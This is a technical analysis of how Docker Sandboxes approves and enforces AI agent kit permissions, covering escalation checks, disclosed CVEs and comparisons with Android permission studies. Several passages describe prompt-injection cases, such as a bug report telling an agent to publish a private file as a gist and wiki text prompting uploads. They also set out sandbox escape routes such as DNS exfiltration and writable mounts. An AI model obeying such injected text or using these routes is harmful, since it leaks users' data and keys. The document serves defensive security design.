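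To supply the credential, someone must run the kit interactively once or write the entry in `credentials.yaml` by hand. A company with fifty build machines would probably copy one file to all of them, so the person who maintains that file would approve unattended launches in advance. This may be more careful than interactive approval, because colleagues can review a change to the file before it takes effect.

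### Port requests

In release 0.51.0, Docker required a separate approval for each port that a kit requests on the loopback address (the computer's internal address). Each request expires after 45 seconds, which suits a developer who has just asked for a preview and is watching the screen. In an unattended run, the request would expire unapproved.

The `approval: none` setting in release 0.53.0 skips approval only for loopback ports whose numbers the host assigns, and these close when the sandbox stops. Fixed port numbers still need approval, probably because other software could connect to them by mistake. For example, if a kit could silently take the port number that the developer's database normally uses, other programs might send their passwords to the sandbox.

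### One approval at launch or one for each action

A credential binding lets one approval cover all later uses of a key. NVIDIA's security testers reject this kind of arrangement for actions that break the isolation rules.

Suppose a developer approves a GitHub token so that an agent can open pull requests, and the approved domains include `gist.github.com`, as they do in Docker's built-in GitHub service. Hours later, the agent reads a bug report with an injected instruction to post a private file as a public gist, a short document on GitHub's site. If the agent complies, the proxy lets the request through because the developer has already approved the token and the domain. An approval prompt at that moment would have shown the developer an action unrelated to the task.

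Asking about the gist would have helped only if the developer read the question. NVIDIA warns in the same guidance that repeated requests lead users to approve risky actions without reviewing them. An agent contacts its model at every step, so if each connection needed approval, the developer would see the question about the gist after a long run of identical requests that the developer was right to approve.

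NVIDIA does not propose anything so extreme. Its guidance has four tiers:

1. The organisation blocks access to critical files outside the project, and no user can override this.
2. The agent reads and writes freely inside the project, except for configuration files.
3. A list permits specific operations that the work requires, such as reading one particular SSH key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves the individual case.

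Manual approval is meant to be a rare fallback. The guidance allows standing permissions if they are narrow, and a kit's request for `api.anthropic.com:443` would easily fit in the third tier. Docker and NVIDIA differ more sharply over who writes the list of permissions. In Docker's local default, the kit's author writes the network rules, and they take effect without anyone being asked to approve them. NVIDIA holds that a sandbox should open no network connection without manual approval, and offers tightly scoped lists to reduce the number of approval requests. A stranger's list that nobody has read hardly meets that standard. An organisation policy does, because the company's administrators decide which destinations the agent can reach.

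Docker's other approvals fall at different points between the two positions. When an organisation marks a destination as requiring approval, Docker prompts the developer when the agent first tries to connect, so the developer can judge the request against the current task. The answer also applies to later attempts, so one approval again covers many actions. Port requests came closest to NVIDIA's rule because Docker prompted for each one, but eight days later it added a way to skip the prompt for the least risky kind.

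NVIDIA wants users to edit an agent's configuration files, including hooks, by hand, and would not let the agent change them even with approval. A default `sbx run` doesn't meet this requirement, since the agent can edit any file in the project. The `--clone` option helps by giving the agent a private copy and mounting the original read-only.

A single approval at launch seems reasonable for access that the agent needs constantly and that can do limited harm, such as a model key tied to one domain. It is a much weaker safeguard for a token that can publish or delete things, because the developer approves it before knowing what the agent will try to do. Besides adding prompts, the developer can create a GitHub token with fewer rights. Docker's HTTP policy rules can also match the path in a web address, so an organisation could block the address for creating gists and still allow pull requests.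 The protection a prompt gives, at launch or later, depends partly on how closely people read it, which has been measured mostly on phones and in browsers.

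## Comparing an update with what was approved

After a developer has approved the Anthropic key for `claude-team` 1.0.0, the descriptor in a newer version of the kit may add a domain that is allowed to receive the key. When the developer runs that version, `sbx` should prompt them to approve the addition, according to Docker's page on credentials. It can detect the added domain because `credentials.yaml` lists the approved domains for each service.

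On a computer without an organisation policy, `sbx` does not ask about a new network destination. It never asked about the kit's old network rules, so it has no approval to compare the new ones with. The agent can reach the added host as soon as the developer creates a sandbox from the new version, unless a deny rule blocks it. Port requests need no comparison with an earlier version, because `sbx` asks about each one unless the kit has the exemption for automatically assigned ports.

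Users may also have to confirm a kit's permissions again when the kit has not changed. In its notes for release 0.54.0, Docker explains that kit permissions need renewed confirmation because the checks now use "stronger service digests", a term it does not define. Since a digest is a hash, `sbx` probably stores a hash of what the kit declared for a service and prompts the user again when a newly calculated hash differs. Changing how the hash is calculated would put every stored hash out of date, even for unchanged kits. The extra confirmation may be worthwhile if the old digests could miss a change, but the user learns nothing about the kit from it.

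The same notes mention "saved kit locks", whose images `sbx` keeps when it cleans up old images. In most packaging tools, a lock lists the exact versions in use, so a kit lock probably ties a sandbox to particular images. That would keep the sandbox's software stable but would not record what access the user had approved.

### When a newer image reaches a sandbox

An existing sandbox does not change when the kit's author publishes an update. Docker explains in its mixin tutorial that reopening a sandbox brings back its original kits. To get a new version, the developer has to create another sandbox.

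Developers can do this without meaning to update anything. Built-in names such as `claude` point to the movable tag `latest`, so a developer who types `sbx run claude` in one project on Monday and in another on Tuesday could get two different kits. Kits that come with `sbx` also skip the credential approval, so in a local sandbox the documented launch would not alert the developer to a new host or a new destination for a key.

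Docker is less clear about when `sbx` downloads the newer image. A computer that already has an image tagged `latest` can use that copy or check the registry to see whether the tag has moved, and Docker's release notes suggest that `sbx` may do either. The built-in shell kit needs the registry on first use, which suggests that later sandboxes can start from a stored copy. But release 0.53.0 lets download retries continue into an agent session that is using a cached image, so `sbx` evidently sometimes looks for an image when it already has one. The notes also mention "pull policies", a term that usually means a setting that controls whether to use the stored copy or check the registry. Creating a sandbox may therefore bring an update, but the developer can't count on it. Pinning the kit's digest ensures that `sbx` uses the same image each time.

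A sandbox that keeps its original kits also keeps their security flaws. Developers who put off creating a new sandbox may later move straight from version 1.0.0 to 1.4.0, and the host must then compare descriptors several releases apart.

### When a grant covers a request

To detect an escalation, the host needs a rule for each kind of access to check whether the existing grant covers a request. Comparing the text of the entries is not enough, because a user who approved `*.example.com` also approved `api.example.com`, although the strings differ.

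The rule becomes exact if the host treats each entry as the set of actions it permits. A network entry is a set of connections, and a credential entry is a set of pairs, each a key and a place it may be sent. Let R be the actions that a request would permit and G the actions that the grant already permits. The grant covers the request if R ⊆ G, meaning every action in R is also in G. If any request fails this test, the whole version is an escalation.

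The next table applies the idea to four kinds of access. It sets out a general method, and `sbx` does not necessarily follow it.

| Access | The grant covers the request if |
|---|---|
| Network | The grant permits every hostname and port that the request matches, in the same phase (setup or running) |
| Credential | The service, login method and phase are the same, and the grant lists every domain that would receive the secret |
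| Path | The requested directory is the approved one or lies inside it, and the request does not turn read access into write access |
| Published port | The port inside the sandbox and the protocol are the same, and the port on the host is no more exposed or predictable than before |

Privileged mode and the SSH agent are simpler, since the user has either approved them or not.

**Hostnames.** In Docker's patterns, `*` stands for one part of a hostname and `**` for any number of parts. The pattern `*.example.com` leaves out `example.com` itself, which is presumably why Docker lists both in an example rule. These cases follow:

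| Approved | Requested | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| `*.example.com:443` | `api.example.com:443` | Yes |
| `*.example.com:443` | `v2.api.example.com:443` | No |
| `*.example.com:443` | `example.com:443` | No |
| `**.example.com:443` | `*.example.com:443` | Yes |
| `api.example.com:443` | `*.example.com:443` | No |
| `api.example.com:443` | `api.example.com` | No, if a rule without a port applies to every port |

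Widening a permission from `docs.example.com` to `*.example.com` is an escalation even if the company behind the domain is trustworthy. Some hosting services give each customer a subdomain, so the wildcard could let the agent send data to any of those customers. It also matches subdomains that nobody has created yet.

**Credentials.** Where a key is sent matters as much as which service it belongs to. Docker's built-in Anthropic service has four domains: `api.anthropic.com`, `console.anthropic.com`, `claude.ai` and `mcp-proxy.anthropic.com`. A grant for the first does not cover the other three. The user may be happy to approve all four, but a program cannot tell from the names that `claude.ai` belongs to the same company as `api.anthropic.com`.

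A careful host would also compare the settings that determine how the secret is sent. If a new version turns on the OAuth passthrough option, the real token enters the sandbox, even though the service and domains stay the same. The request header can matter too. Docker warns that a service may repeat a request's headers in an error message. The proxy masks only custom secrets in such replies, meaning those that users set up themselves without a kit. If a kit moved an ordinary API key to a header that the service repeats, the agent might be able to read the key in the reply.

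**Paths.** The host has to compare the directories that paths lead to, because the target of a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) can change. If a developer approves the link `~/shared` and it later points to `~/private`, the request has the same text but exposes different files. Comparing two kit descriptors would not find this change, because it is on the developer's own computer. Since release 0.54.0, `sbx` has refused a saved mount at startup if its source now leads to a different directory. The developer then has to remove the mount and add the intended directory again.

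**Deny rules.** Removing a deny rule can widen access even if the list of allowed hosts stays the same. For example, a developer's own rules might allow `*.example.net` while version 1.0.0 of a kit denies `uploads.example.net`. If the next version drops the denial, the agent gains access to the upload site through the developer's rule. A host could detect this by recalculating the combined policy of the whole sandbox. A simpler method is to treat every removed or narrowed deny rule as an escalation, though this leads to a needless question when no other rule allows the destination.

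**Unknown types.** If a host does not recognize an entry's type, or the type's version (such as a future `network-policy@2`), it cannot calculate R and so cannot show that the grant covers it. The host should therefore count the entry as an escalation and refuse the update, unless the kit also offers an older alternative that the host understands. Asking the user would help little, because the host could not explain what the entry does.

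Updating the host software can also change what the grant means. In release 0.53.0, Docker made its HTTP policy rules ignore letter case in web addresses, and told users to review rules that relied on case. A rule that had allowed only `/Reports` would then allow `/reports` as well, so G would grow without any change to a kit. A host that stores its grants should therefore record the version of its matching rules with them, and check the grants again when those rules change.

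### One invented update and three checks

The following update to `claude-team` is invented. Version 1.0.0 has the two permission requests from Docker's tutorial, and the developer has accepted both. Version 1.1.0 makes five requests:

| Request in version 1.1.0 | Does the grant cover it? |
|---|---|
| Connect to `api.anthropic.com:443` | Yes |
| Send the Anthropic API key to `api.anthropic.com` | Yes |
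| Connect to `relay.example.net:443` | No, the host is new |
| Send the Anthropic API key to `relay.example.net` | No, the key has a new destination |
| Publish port 3000 of the sandbox on an automatically assigned port of the developer's computer | No, the port is new |

The three new requests may have a harmless explanation. The team might have set up a relay that counts each project's spending on the model, and a preview page for the websites the agent builds. An intruder who had taken over the author's account could write the same lines to collect other people's keys.

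The invented release 1.0.1 changes only the default version of Claude Code, from 2.1.278 to a newer one, and requests the same access as 1.0.0. A good check would prompt for approval of 1.1.0 but not 1.0.1.

| Check | Version 1.0.1 | Version 1.1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service name only | Silent | Silent | Misses the escalation |
| Hash of the whole declaration | Asks | Asks | Asks needlessly about 1.0.1 |
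| Coverage | Silent | Asks about three requests | Correct for both |

A host that checks only the service name finds `anthropic` among the approved services and continues. It misses the relay and the port, so the proxy would put the real key into requests to `relay.example.net`. Docker Sandboxes had a flaw with this effect until a patch on 30 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* (2026).

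Comparing hashes of the whole declaration always detects the change, because any edit to the text produces a different value. But in this kit the descriptor includes the version number of Claude Code, so each new default version would prompt users to review permissions that had not changed, as would correcting a spelling mistake in the kit's description. Users who see the prompt every week will probably stop reading it before version 1.1.0 arrives. The hash also does not show what changed, so the host has to keep the old declaration to display the difference.

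The coverage check prompts for approval only when access grows, and it can list only the three new requests. Its weakness is that the programmer has to get every comparison right. If the code wrongly treated `v2.api.example.com` as a match for `*.example.com`, the host would accept an escalation without prompting. An error in a hash comparison would more likely cause an unnecessary prompt.

The host can combine the two methods by checking the hash first. It can skip the detailed comparison if the hash still matches and neither the grant nor the host's own rules have changed. If the hash differs, the host checks coverage and decides whether to ask. `sbx` may already use something between the two methods. With a separate digest for each service, it could ignore the new Claude Code number in 1.0.1 and still react to the key's new destination in 1.1.0. Whether it would also react to a reworded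 description depends on which fields Docker includes in the digest.

After finding an escalation, the host has to decide what to run. It can keep running version 1.0.0 until the developer answers, which is the safest choice but delays security fixes. It can also start version 1.1.0 with the old grant. The agent would then keep its direct connection to Anthropic but lack the relay and the preview page, and it might fail if the new code depends on either. In a comparable situation, Chrome disables an extension until the user accepts the new permissions. When an agent runs in a nightly job, nobody is there to accept them, so staying with the approved version is usually better than a failed run.

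The developer may also want to grant only part of what the kit requests. If they accept the port and refuse the relay, the new grant contains the original two items and the port. The host should save this grant, not the full list from version 1.1.0, for the next comparison.

### Why the last approved grant is the baseline

Suppose the developer never runs version 1.1.0. Version 1.2.0 then corrects the agent's instructions and makes the same five requests as 1.1.0. A host that compares 1.2.0 with 1.1.0 finds no new access and starts the kit without asking, so the relay is now in use even though nobody on this computer has approved it.

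If the host compares 1.2.0 with the last approved grant, it finds the same three additions it would have found in 1.1.0. The number of versions in between makes no difference. If the host compared each update only with the previous version, an intruder could exploit this by publishing two updates a minute apart, the first to add the relay and the second to make it look established.

One user may have accepted version 1.1.0 while another is still on 1.0.0, so a registry cannot make the comparison for everyone. It can help reviewers by showing how two versions differ, but the comparison with what a user approved has to take place where the grant is stored.

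The same person can have different grants on different hosts. Help Net Security quotes Mark Cavage, Docker's president, promising developers the same policies on a laptop and in Docker's cloud. But credentials must be set up separately in the cloud, so an approval on the laptop does not guarantee the same access there.

Refused requests must stay out of the baseline. When a developer declines a credential, `sbx` writes no entry, so it will presumably prompt again at a later launch. This is safe, but a developer who has to keep refusing the same request may eventually approve it. The host could instead store the refusal with the exact request and prompt again only if the request changes.

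The baseline must also exclude access that the user has withdrawn. In release 0.53.0, Docker fixed a security flaw with automatically assigned ports, so a port the user had unpublished now stays closed after a restart.

It is harder to decide what should happen when a kit stops requesting something. If version 1.3.0 drops the relay and 1.4.0 brings it back, a host that still has the old approval will allow the relay without asking the developer. The host could instead remove the relay from the grant when the developer starts using 1.3.0. It would then have to ask again if the author had dropped the entry by mistake and later restored it, but approvals wouldn't pile up for features that no longer exist.

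The host must also recognize that two images are versions of the same kit. It can compare their names without the tags, but names change. The full reference for Docker's Kiro agent was `sbx/kiro-kit` in version 0.42, as Docker's troubleshooting page shows, and later became `sbx/kiro`. A host that matched grants by name would have treated the renamed kit as new and asked about all its access, which would be inconvenient but safe. If the host instead guessed that similar names belonged to the same kit, it could transfer a grant to an image imitating that kit.

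Docker's credential bindings avoid this problem because they name a service rather than a kit. For the same reason, version 1.1.0 might not trigger a question about the key if the developer had already approved `relay.example.net` while using another kit. To keep a baseline specific to `claude-team`, the host would also have to record the kit's name in each entry.

### Two approved mixins and a new route for data

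A coverage check examines one request at a time, so it misses data routes that exist only when mixins are combined. Suppose a developer has approved two hypothetical mixins and always used them in separate sandboxes. `wiki-reader` reads a company's internal wiki with a stored token, and `crash-report` sends error files to `uploads.example.net`, a public storage service.

The developer then starts a sandbox with both mixins. Every request matches an earlier approval, so the coverage check finds nothing new. Yet the agent can now read a confidential page and upload it. An attacker could prompt it to do so by injecting an instruction into the wiki.

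The number of these routes grows faster than the list of permissions. A sandbox with three private sources and four outside destinations has twelve possible routes, since data from each source can go to each destination. A fifth destination adds one line to the list and three more routes.

A host could handle this by storing a grant for each combination of kits as well as for each kit. A developer would then get a question the first time they launch both mixins together, even if they had already approved each one. But ten mixins form 45 pairs, so a developer who tries them freely would face many questions. A kit set reduces the work for a team, because one person can review the combined list for everyone.

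Another approach is for the host to ask for approval only when an update gives a sandbox with private data access to a new outside destination. It is hard to decide which destinations should count. A descriptor has no field that marks a destination as an upload site, and an agent can hide data in the address of an ordinary web request, so on a strict reading almost every destination counts. The host can still make its question more informative by showing the new request next to the access the sandbox already has. For example, "connect to `uploads.example.net`" looks much more suspicious when the user can see that the sandbox can already "read the internal wiki".

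Adding a mixin to an existing sandbox requires extra care. According to Docker, `sbx kit add` in the version 2 format restarts the sandbox but preserves its packages, volumes and the agent's history, and the user cannot remove a kit from a running sandbox afterwards. If the agent copied wiki pages into its notes last week, those notes are still there when the upload site becomes available. It is safer to create a new sandbox for the combination and leave the old files behind.

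### New behaviour under old permissions

An update can make an agent more dangerous without requesting new permissions. Version 1.0.1 of `claude-team` installs a different build of Claude Code. If an intruder had replaced that build with a program that inserts security holes into the user's project, the permission requests would not change. The image's new digest would not reveal the replacement, because every legitimate update also changes the digest.

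Changes to the agent's instructions are just as hard to detect from the permissions. `claude-team` keeps its instructions in `context.md`, and the descriptor contains only that file's name, so an author can rewrite the instructions without changing the descriptor. Docker also lets authors put the instructions directly in the descriptor, where a hash of the whole declaration would detect the edit. A coverage check would not detect the change in either case.

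A reviewer needs other evidence for such changes. For version 2 kits, Docker provides a provenance record that lists the digests of the kit's content and the image it uses. If the author publishes from a Git working tree, the record also includes the source commit, so a reviewer can look up what changed in the code. Docker does not sign this record by default, so someone able to replace the kit could probably replace the record too. If users require signatures, the default policy trusts only Docker employees as signers, so a team must add its own signers to run kits it has signed itself.

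Comparing permissions also doesn't show what an approved host can access. A company's package mirror may fetch files from the public internet on request, so an agent with access to the mirror can obtain material through it from sites that the agent's own rules block. The mirror's administrator could add such a feature without any change to the kit's descriptor.

Docker's own tools include similar go-betweens. One is its gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The gateway runs on the host and logs in to tool servers on the agent's behalf. Depending on which servers the user has connected, an agent that can use the gateway may be able to read a calendar or change a database. Users can list a local sandbox's connected servers with `sbx inspect`, but a reviewer who looks only at the kit's network rules would not see them.

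Release 0.53.0 added a more powerful link of this kind. If the user turns on `claude.chrome` and installs a browser extension, Claude Code can use the Chrome browser on the user's computer from inside the sandbox. The browser has its own network connection, and its user may be logged in to many websites, so it can presumably reach places that the sandbox's egress proxy would block. The setting is off by default. Turning it off again blocks new connections, but open browser sessions continue until the user ends them.

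## Flaws that separated approval from enforcement in Docker Sandboxes

On 30 November 2026, the security company Endor Labs disclosed a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes reused credential approvals, and Docker released a fix in version 0.55.0 the same day. Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, writes in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that a kit from an outside author could obtain one legitimate approval and later, through an update, send the developer's real key to an attacker. The title is the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Press reports mostly repeat Kennedy's findings, so the details come from one source, although Docker's fix supports the main point.

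### One approval and a later change of destination

When a developer approves the Anthropic key for `claude-team`, the approval covers one destination, `api.anthropic.com`. According to *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026), Docker added this approval step for outside kits in version 0.43.0, the first version with the flaw.

On later runs, `sbx` looked up the service and ignored the domain:

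| Part of the approval | Did `sbx` record it? | Did `sbx` check it on later runs before 0.55.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Service, such as `anthropic` | Yes | Yes |
| Domains that may receive the key | Yes | No |
| Name of the kit | No | No |
| Version of the kit | No | No |

An update could therefore name a different server as the destination for the Anthropic key. The agent would send its usual request with a placeholder, and the proxy would insert the real key because the developer had already approved `anthropic`. The developer would see no new prompt or list of changes. The attacker would need the earlier approval and a small edit to the kit, but no access to the developer's computer.

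The sandbox also had to be able to connect to the attacker's server. On a computer without an organisation policy, the same update could add a network rule allowing this. Under an organisation policy, the proxy should have stopped the request before it fetched the key, unless the organisation allowed that server.

Faisal reports that Endor Labs advises developers to review a kit whenever they rerun it from a tag, branch or folder, because the contents of each can change between runs. A folder inside the project needs particular care because the agent can normally edit it, so an injected instruction could make the agent change the kit without any help from the kit's author. A developer who had pinned the kit's digest would have kept the approved version and its original destination.

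The proxy on the host sent the key to the wrong server, but the key stayed out of the microVM. Strictly speaking, then, the flaw didn't break Docker's promise that keys never enter the sandbox, though Faisal writes that it did. An attacker who could get the proxy to misdirect the key didn't need to break out of the microVM.

### The gap between the recorded grant and the grant in use

The coverage test treats a credential grant as a set of pairs, each a key and a destination. Here the recorded grant was

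G = {(Anthropic key, `api.anthropic.com`)}.

If an update asks to send the same key to `relay.example.net`, its request is

R = {(Anthropic key, `relay.example.net`)}.

R is not a subset of G, so the update is an escalation. But the old code compared only the first half of each pair. In effect, it used a much larger grant:

G′ = {(Anthropic key, d) : d is any destination that the network rules allow}.

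The developer had approved G, but the proxy enforced G′. The approval prompt and the file that stored the answer were both correct, so a developer who checked `credentials.yaml` would have found the right domain.

The host could have caught the difference at two points. At launch, it could have compared the kit's new request with the binding and asked the developer to decide about the change, as Docker's documentation describes. When the agent made a request, the proxy could have compared the destination with the binding and withheld the key if they didn't match. The proxy's check is the more important safeguard because it still works if the launch check has a bug or another part of the software changes the destination after launch.

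Docker introduced its "stronger service digests" in release 0.54.0, two weeks before the fix. PCQuest gives the affected range as 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which includes that release, so the digests evidently did not tie a key to its destination.

Docker's published release dates show that 0.43.0 came out between 19 August and 3 November, so the flaw was in released software for between four and fifteen weeks.

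### Thirteen services and no reported victim

The faulty code handled keys for all thirteen of Docker's built-in services: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The published demonstration used a test credential for Anthropic, according to PCQuest. The attack would probably have worked on the other twelve too, because they shared the same code.

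The harm from a stolen key depends on the service. With a key for a language model, an attacker can run up charges or exhaust the owner's quota. A GitHub token may give access to private repositories, depending on its permissions. Docker stores a service's key for all sandboxes by default, so a bad kit in one experiment could expose the key that the developer uses for every other project on the machine.

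Endor Labs, which found the flaw and sells security products, rated it 8.2 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in the "high" band. The score seems reasonable for an attack that can take a working key without the developer doing anything more than running the agent.

None of the accounts names a victim. PCQuest says the findings "do not confirm widespread exploitation", which is weaker than saying that nobody exploited the flaw. The logs would not have helped much in detecting theft. According to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the policy log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had inserted a key. An administrator checking for theft would have to look for unfamiliar hosts among the allowed connections and compare the provider's usage records with the team's own work.

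### What version 0.55.0 changed

According to IT之家, the proxy has been limited to the destinations in the binding since version 0.55.0, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens. `sbx` also treats a binding with no approved destination as missing. A team with unattended jobs should therefore check before upgrading that every entry in `credentials.yaml` lists its domains, or the jobs may start without the key.

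Docker had made a similar correction four weeks earlier for custom secrets. Before release 0.51.0, the proxy could insert a custom secret that had no destination hosts listed. It now refuses, and users have to add explicit hosts to repair old entries. In both cases the software had accepted an empty list of destinations, when the safe interpretation is that the secret should not be sent anywhere.

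Even after the fix, different kits can probably share one approval, because nothing in IT之家's description suggests that a binding now names the kit. Version 0.55.0 will also enforce any approval a developer gave to a hostile domain by mistake, so Endor Labs recommends reviewing old approvals as well as upgrading.

Upgrading also doesn't disable a leaked key, which works until its owner cancels it. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to replace their keys if they find suspicious activity. Since the theft could be hidden in the logs, a developer who repeatedly ran an outside kit from a movable tag during the affected period might reasonably replace the keys even without finding any.

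### Four smaller gaps

In four other flaws in Docker Sandboxes, the running sandbox also failed to keep to a limit set by the user or the documentation.

| Flaw | Declared limit | What happened in practice | CVSS severity | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12039 | The sandbox can contact only hosts on the allow list | Programs could send DNS lookups for any name | 5.7, medium | Up to 0.32.x affected |
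| CVE-2026-12539 | The sandbox cannot send ICMP traffic | The block disappeared after a restart of Docker's background program | 5.7, medium | Up to 0.32.x affected |
| CVE-2026-18171 | Programs can read a mounted directory but not change it | Programs could write to it through a second path | 5.7, medium | Disclosed on 12 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-126330 | A port stays closed after the user unpublishes it | The port opened again when the sandbox restarted | None in Docker's notes | Fixed in 0.53.0 |

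**DNS lookups.** DNS turns a hostname into a numeric address. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that the proxy checked web traffic against the allow list, but a separate DNS server in the sandbox's network passed every lookup to the host without checking the list. A lookup can carry data because the name is sent to a server that the domain's owner controls. An agent could hide part of a password in the name it looked up, and that data would leave before the proxy had any web request to block. This method is slow, but it can still leak something as short as an API key.

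VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution communication channel to intended endpoints* gives the affected range, so 0.33.0 was presumably the first corrected release. The same applies to the ICMP flaw. Both flaws are older than versions 2 and 3 of the kit format, but they still matter to the design because a network entry in a descriptor is only useful if the host controls every way data can leave.

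**ICMP after a restart.** Docker blocked ICMP, which carries pings and network error messages, when it first created a sandbox's network. When Docker's background program restarted, it rebuilt the network from saved records without the block, according to *CVE-2026-12539 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. A sandbox that survived the restart could send ICMP traffic to any host. Testing the block in a new sandbox would not have revealed the flaw.

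**The writable mount.** The host shares a directory with a local sandbox's microVM, and software inside the microVM then makes it available to the agent's container. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes how Docker applied the read-only setting only at the second stage, which left the directory writable in the microVM. Even a program without administrator rights could reach it there. The flaw affected directories that the user attached to a running sandbox. If a developer attached a folder of shared scripts as read-only, the agent could alter a script that the developer later ran on the host.

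Docker assigned a CVE number to the flaw that reopened closed ports after a restart, but gave no severity score in its notes. The flaw affected automatically assigned ports, which by default accept connections only from the same computer, so the exposure was probably small. Still, a user who had closed a port would have had little reason to check it again after a restart.

The three scores of 5.7 cover different kinds of harm. In OSV's entries for the DNS flaw and the ICMP flaw (OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026)), the scores reflect a serious loss of confidentiality, while the score for the mount reflects damage to files. All three apply to an attacker who can already run code in the sandbox. Getting that far would be hard on an ordinary server, but it is easier with an agent, because a paragraph in a README can lead the agent to run an attacker's code. The "medium" rating may therefore understate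 the risk here.

In both the ICMP and port cases, the limit failed after a restart. When a host rebuilds a sandbox from saved records, it has to reapply every part of the grant, including anything the user has refused or withdrawn. Docker seems to have recognised the problem for files as well. From release 0.53.0 onwards, a restarting sandbox checks its mounts against the filesystem policy and the original directories, and `sbx` rejects saved records that do not match.

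### Other disclosures and the limits of counting

People have disclosed other flaws in Docker Sandboxes besides these five, and at least one was more severe. The Hacker News' *Docker* page reports a critical flaw, CVE-2026-77179, which Docker announced on 15 September. On macOS, it let malicious code in the virtual machine read or change files on the computer outside the shared project directory, with the rights of the user account that ran the virtual machine.

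Two more flaws involved copying files with `sbx cp`. Kennedy had earlier found CVE-2026-103916, which let an agent use a symbolic link to read or overwrite files outside its approved folders, including SSH keys. Docker finished fixing it in release 0.51.0. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes CVE-2026-17106, which let a hostile container write files outside the destination the user had chosen for a copy. Docker confirmed that this flaw also affected copies out of a sandbox.

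These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many sandboxes people have launched, how many limits held or how often attackers tried to get past them. The number of disclosures also depends on how hard researchers look, and Kennedy alone accounts for two. A competing sandbox with no CVE entries may be safer, or researchers may have examined it less. All the cases come from one young product, so they are weak evidence of how often other designs fail.

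The five flaws show that a reviewer can read a descriptor and approve it carefully and still be wrong about what the agent can do. Sandbox tests should try forbidden actions as well as permitted ones, and repeat them after a restart and after a kit update. A test that only confirmed that the agent could reach Anthropic with its key would have passed despite all five flaws.

### When the host interprets a declaration wrongly

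Limits can also fail when the host interprets a rule differently from how its author intended. For example, Docker's parser accepts version 2 network patterns, such as blocks of addresses, that Docker does not yet enforce.

Deny rules are the main concern because nothing visibly fails when they have no effect. If a kit denies a company's internal addresses but the developer's own rules allow one of those servers, the agent can still reach it. The gap has no CVE number, and readers can learn about it from the documentation but not from the descriptor alone.

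A parser that rejected these patterns would be safer until Docker could enforce them, because a kit's author would get an error and could list the hosts one by one. Accepting the patterns early means kits will not need rewriting later, but until Docker enforces them, users have less protection than the file suggests.

Docker's release 0.54.0 fixed a cloud fault in which a kit's allow list could replace the account's network policy. The replacement could widen access or narrow it. If a company had allowed its model provider and denied a file-sharing site, a kit that listed the site could have removed the denial and opened the connection. A kit that listed only one of ten hosts the account allowed could instead have made the sandbox stricter. In either case, the kit's request replaced the grant, even though the account's owner was supposed to decide what to grant. Docker listed the fix among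 its ordinary cloud changes, without a CVE number or a severity score.

Some commands also applied an instruction more broadly than the user meant. Before release 0.51.0, a network policy command with an empty value for `--sandbox` changed the rules for every sandbox, which could easily happen when a script failed to fill in the sandbox's name. Until release 0.53.0, the cloud versions of the secret and policy commands silently ignored options that worked only locally. The commands now return an error in both cases.

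Since release 0.54.0, `sbx policy check network` has shown which rule allows a destination, so developers can tell whether the permission comes from the company's policy, their own rules or a kit. The command would not have revealed the DNS flaw, because it reports the policy's decisions and those lookups never reached the policy.

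## Android, Chrome and Flatpak: earlier experience with permission lists

Android app packages have included permission lists since 2008. Chrome extensions and programs packaged with Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux desktop software, also include them. The makers of all three had to decide when to ask the user for permission and what to do when an update requests more access. Most of the measurements come from Android.

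### Android's move from installation to run time

An Android developer lists the permissions an app needs in a file called `AndroidManifest.xml`. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, the system grants normal permissions, which carry little risk, without asking. Dangerous permissions, such as access to contacts or location, need the user's approval.

Up to version 5.1, Android asked the user to approve an app's list of permissions before installing it, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Since version 6.0, released in October 2015, an app must ask for any permission that Android classes as dangerous while it is running, and the user can refuse one request and still use the rest of the app. The Android Open Source Project explains that this gives users more context for their decision.

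| | Android 5.1 and earlier | Android 6.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| When the user decides | Before installation | When the running app asks |
| Can the user refuse a single request? | No | Yes |
| An update adds a dangerous permission of a new kind | The update waits for approval | The app has to ask before using it |
| An update adds one related to an approved permission | The update waits for approval, until a change in 2014 | Android grants it without asking |

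Docker's credential prompt resembles the older model, because it usually appears before the agent has done anything. Moving the prompt to run time would help less than it did on phones. When someone taps a button to take a picture and the app then asks for the camera, the reason is obvious. An agent may ask for access to a new host an hour into a task, with nobody watching, because of something it has just read. An attacker's text could have shaped both the request and any explanation that came with it.

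Kits declare network access more precisely than Android apps do. Android treats internet access as a normal permission, so an app allowed to read contacts can send them to any server. A kit must list the hosts it connects to, although a user without an organisation policy may never see the list.

### How many users read the list

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported two studies of people who used the older model. They surveyed 308 Android users online, recruiting them through advertisements in apps and rewarding them with a free song. They also interviewed 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area in a coffee shop.

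The researchers did not tell the interview participants that the study was about security. They asked each person to find and install a coupon app on their own phone while talking through the process. The installation page listed the app's permissions. The researchers noted whether the participant clicked on the list or mentioned it, then asked what had been on the page. They excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew such a list existed, and ten had never noticed it.

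The four people make up 17% of the interview group, which is too small to give a precise percentage (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%). In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. It is reassuring that observation and self-reports gave similar results.

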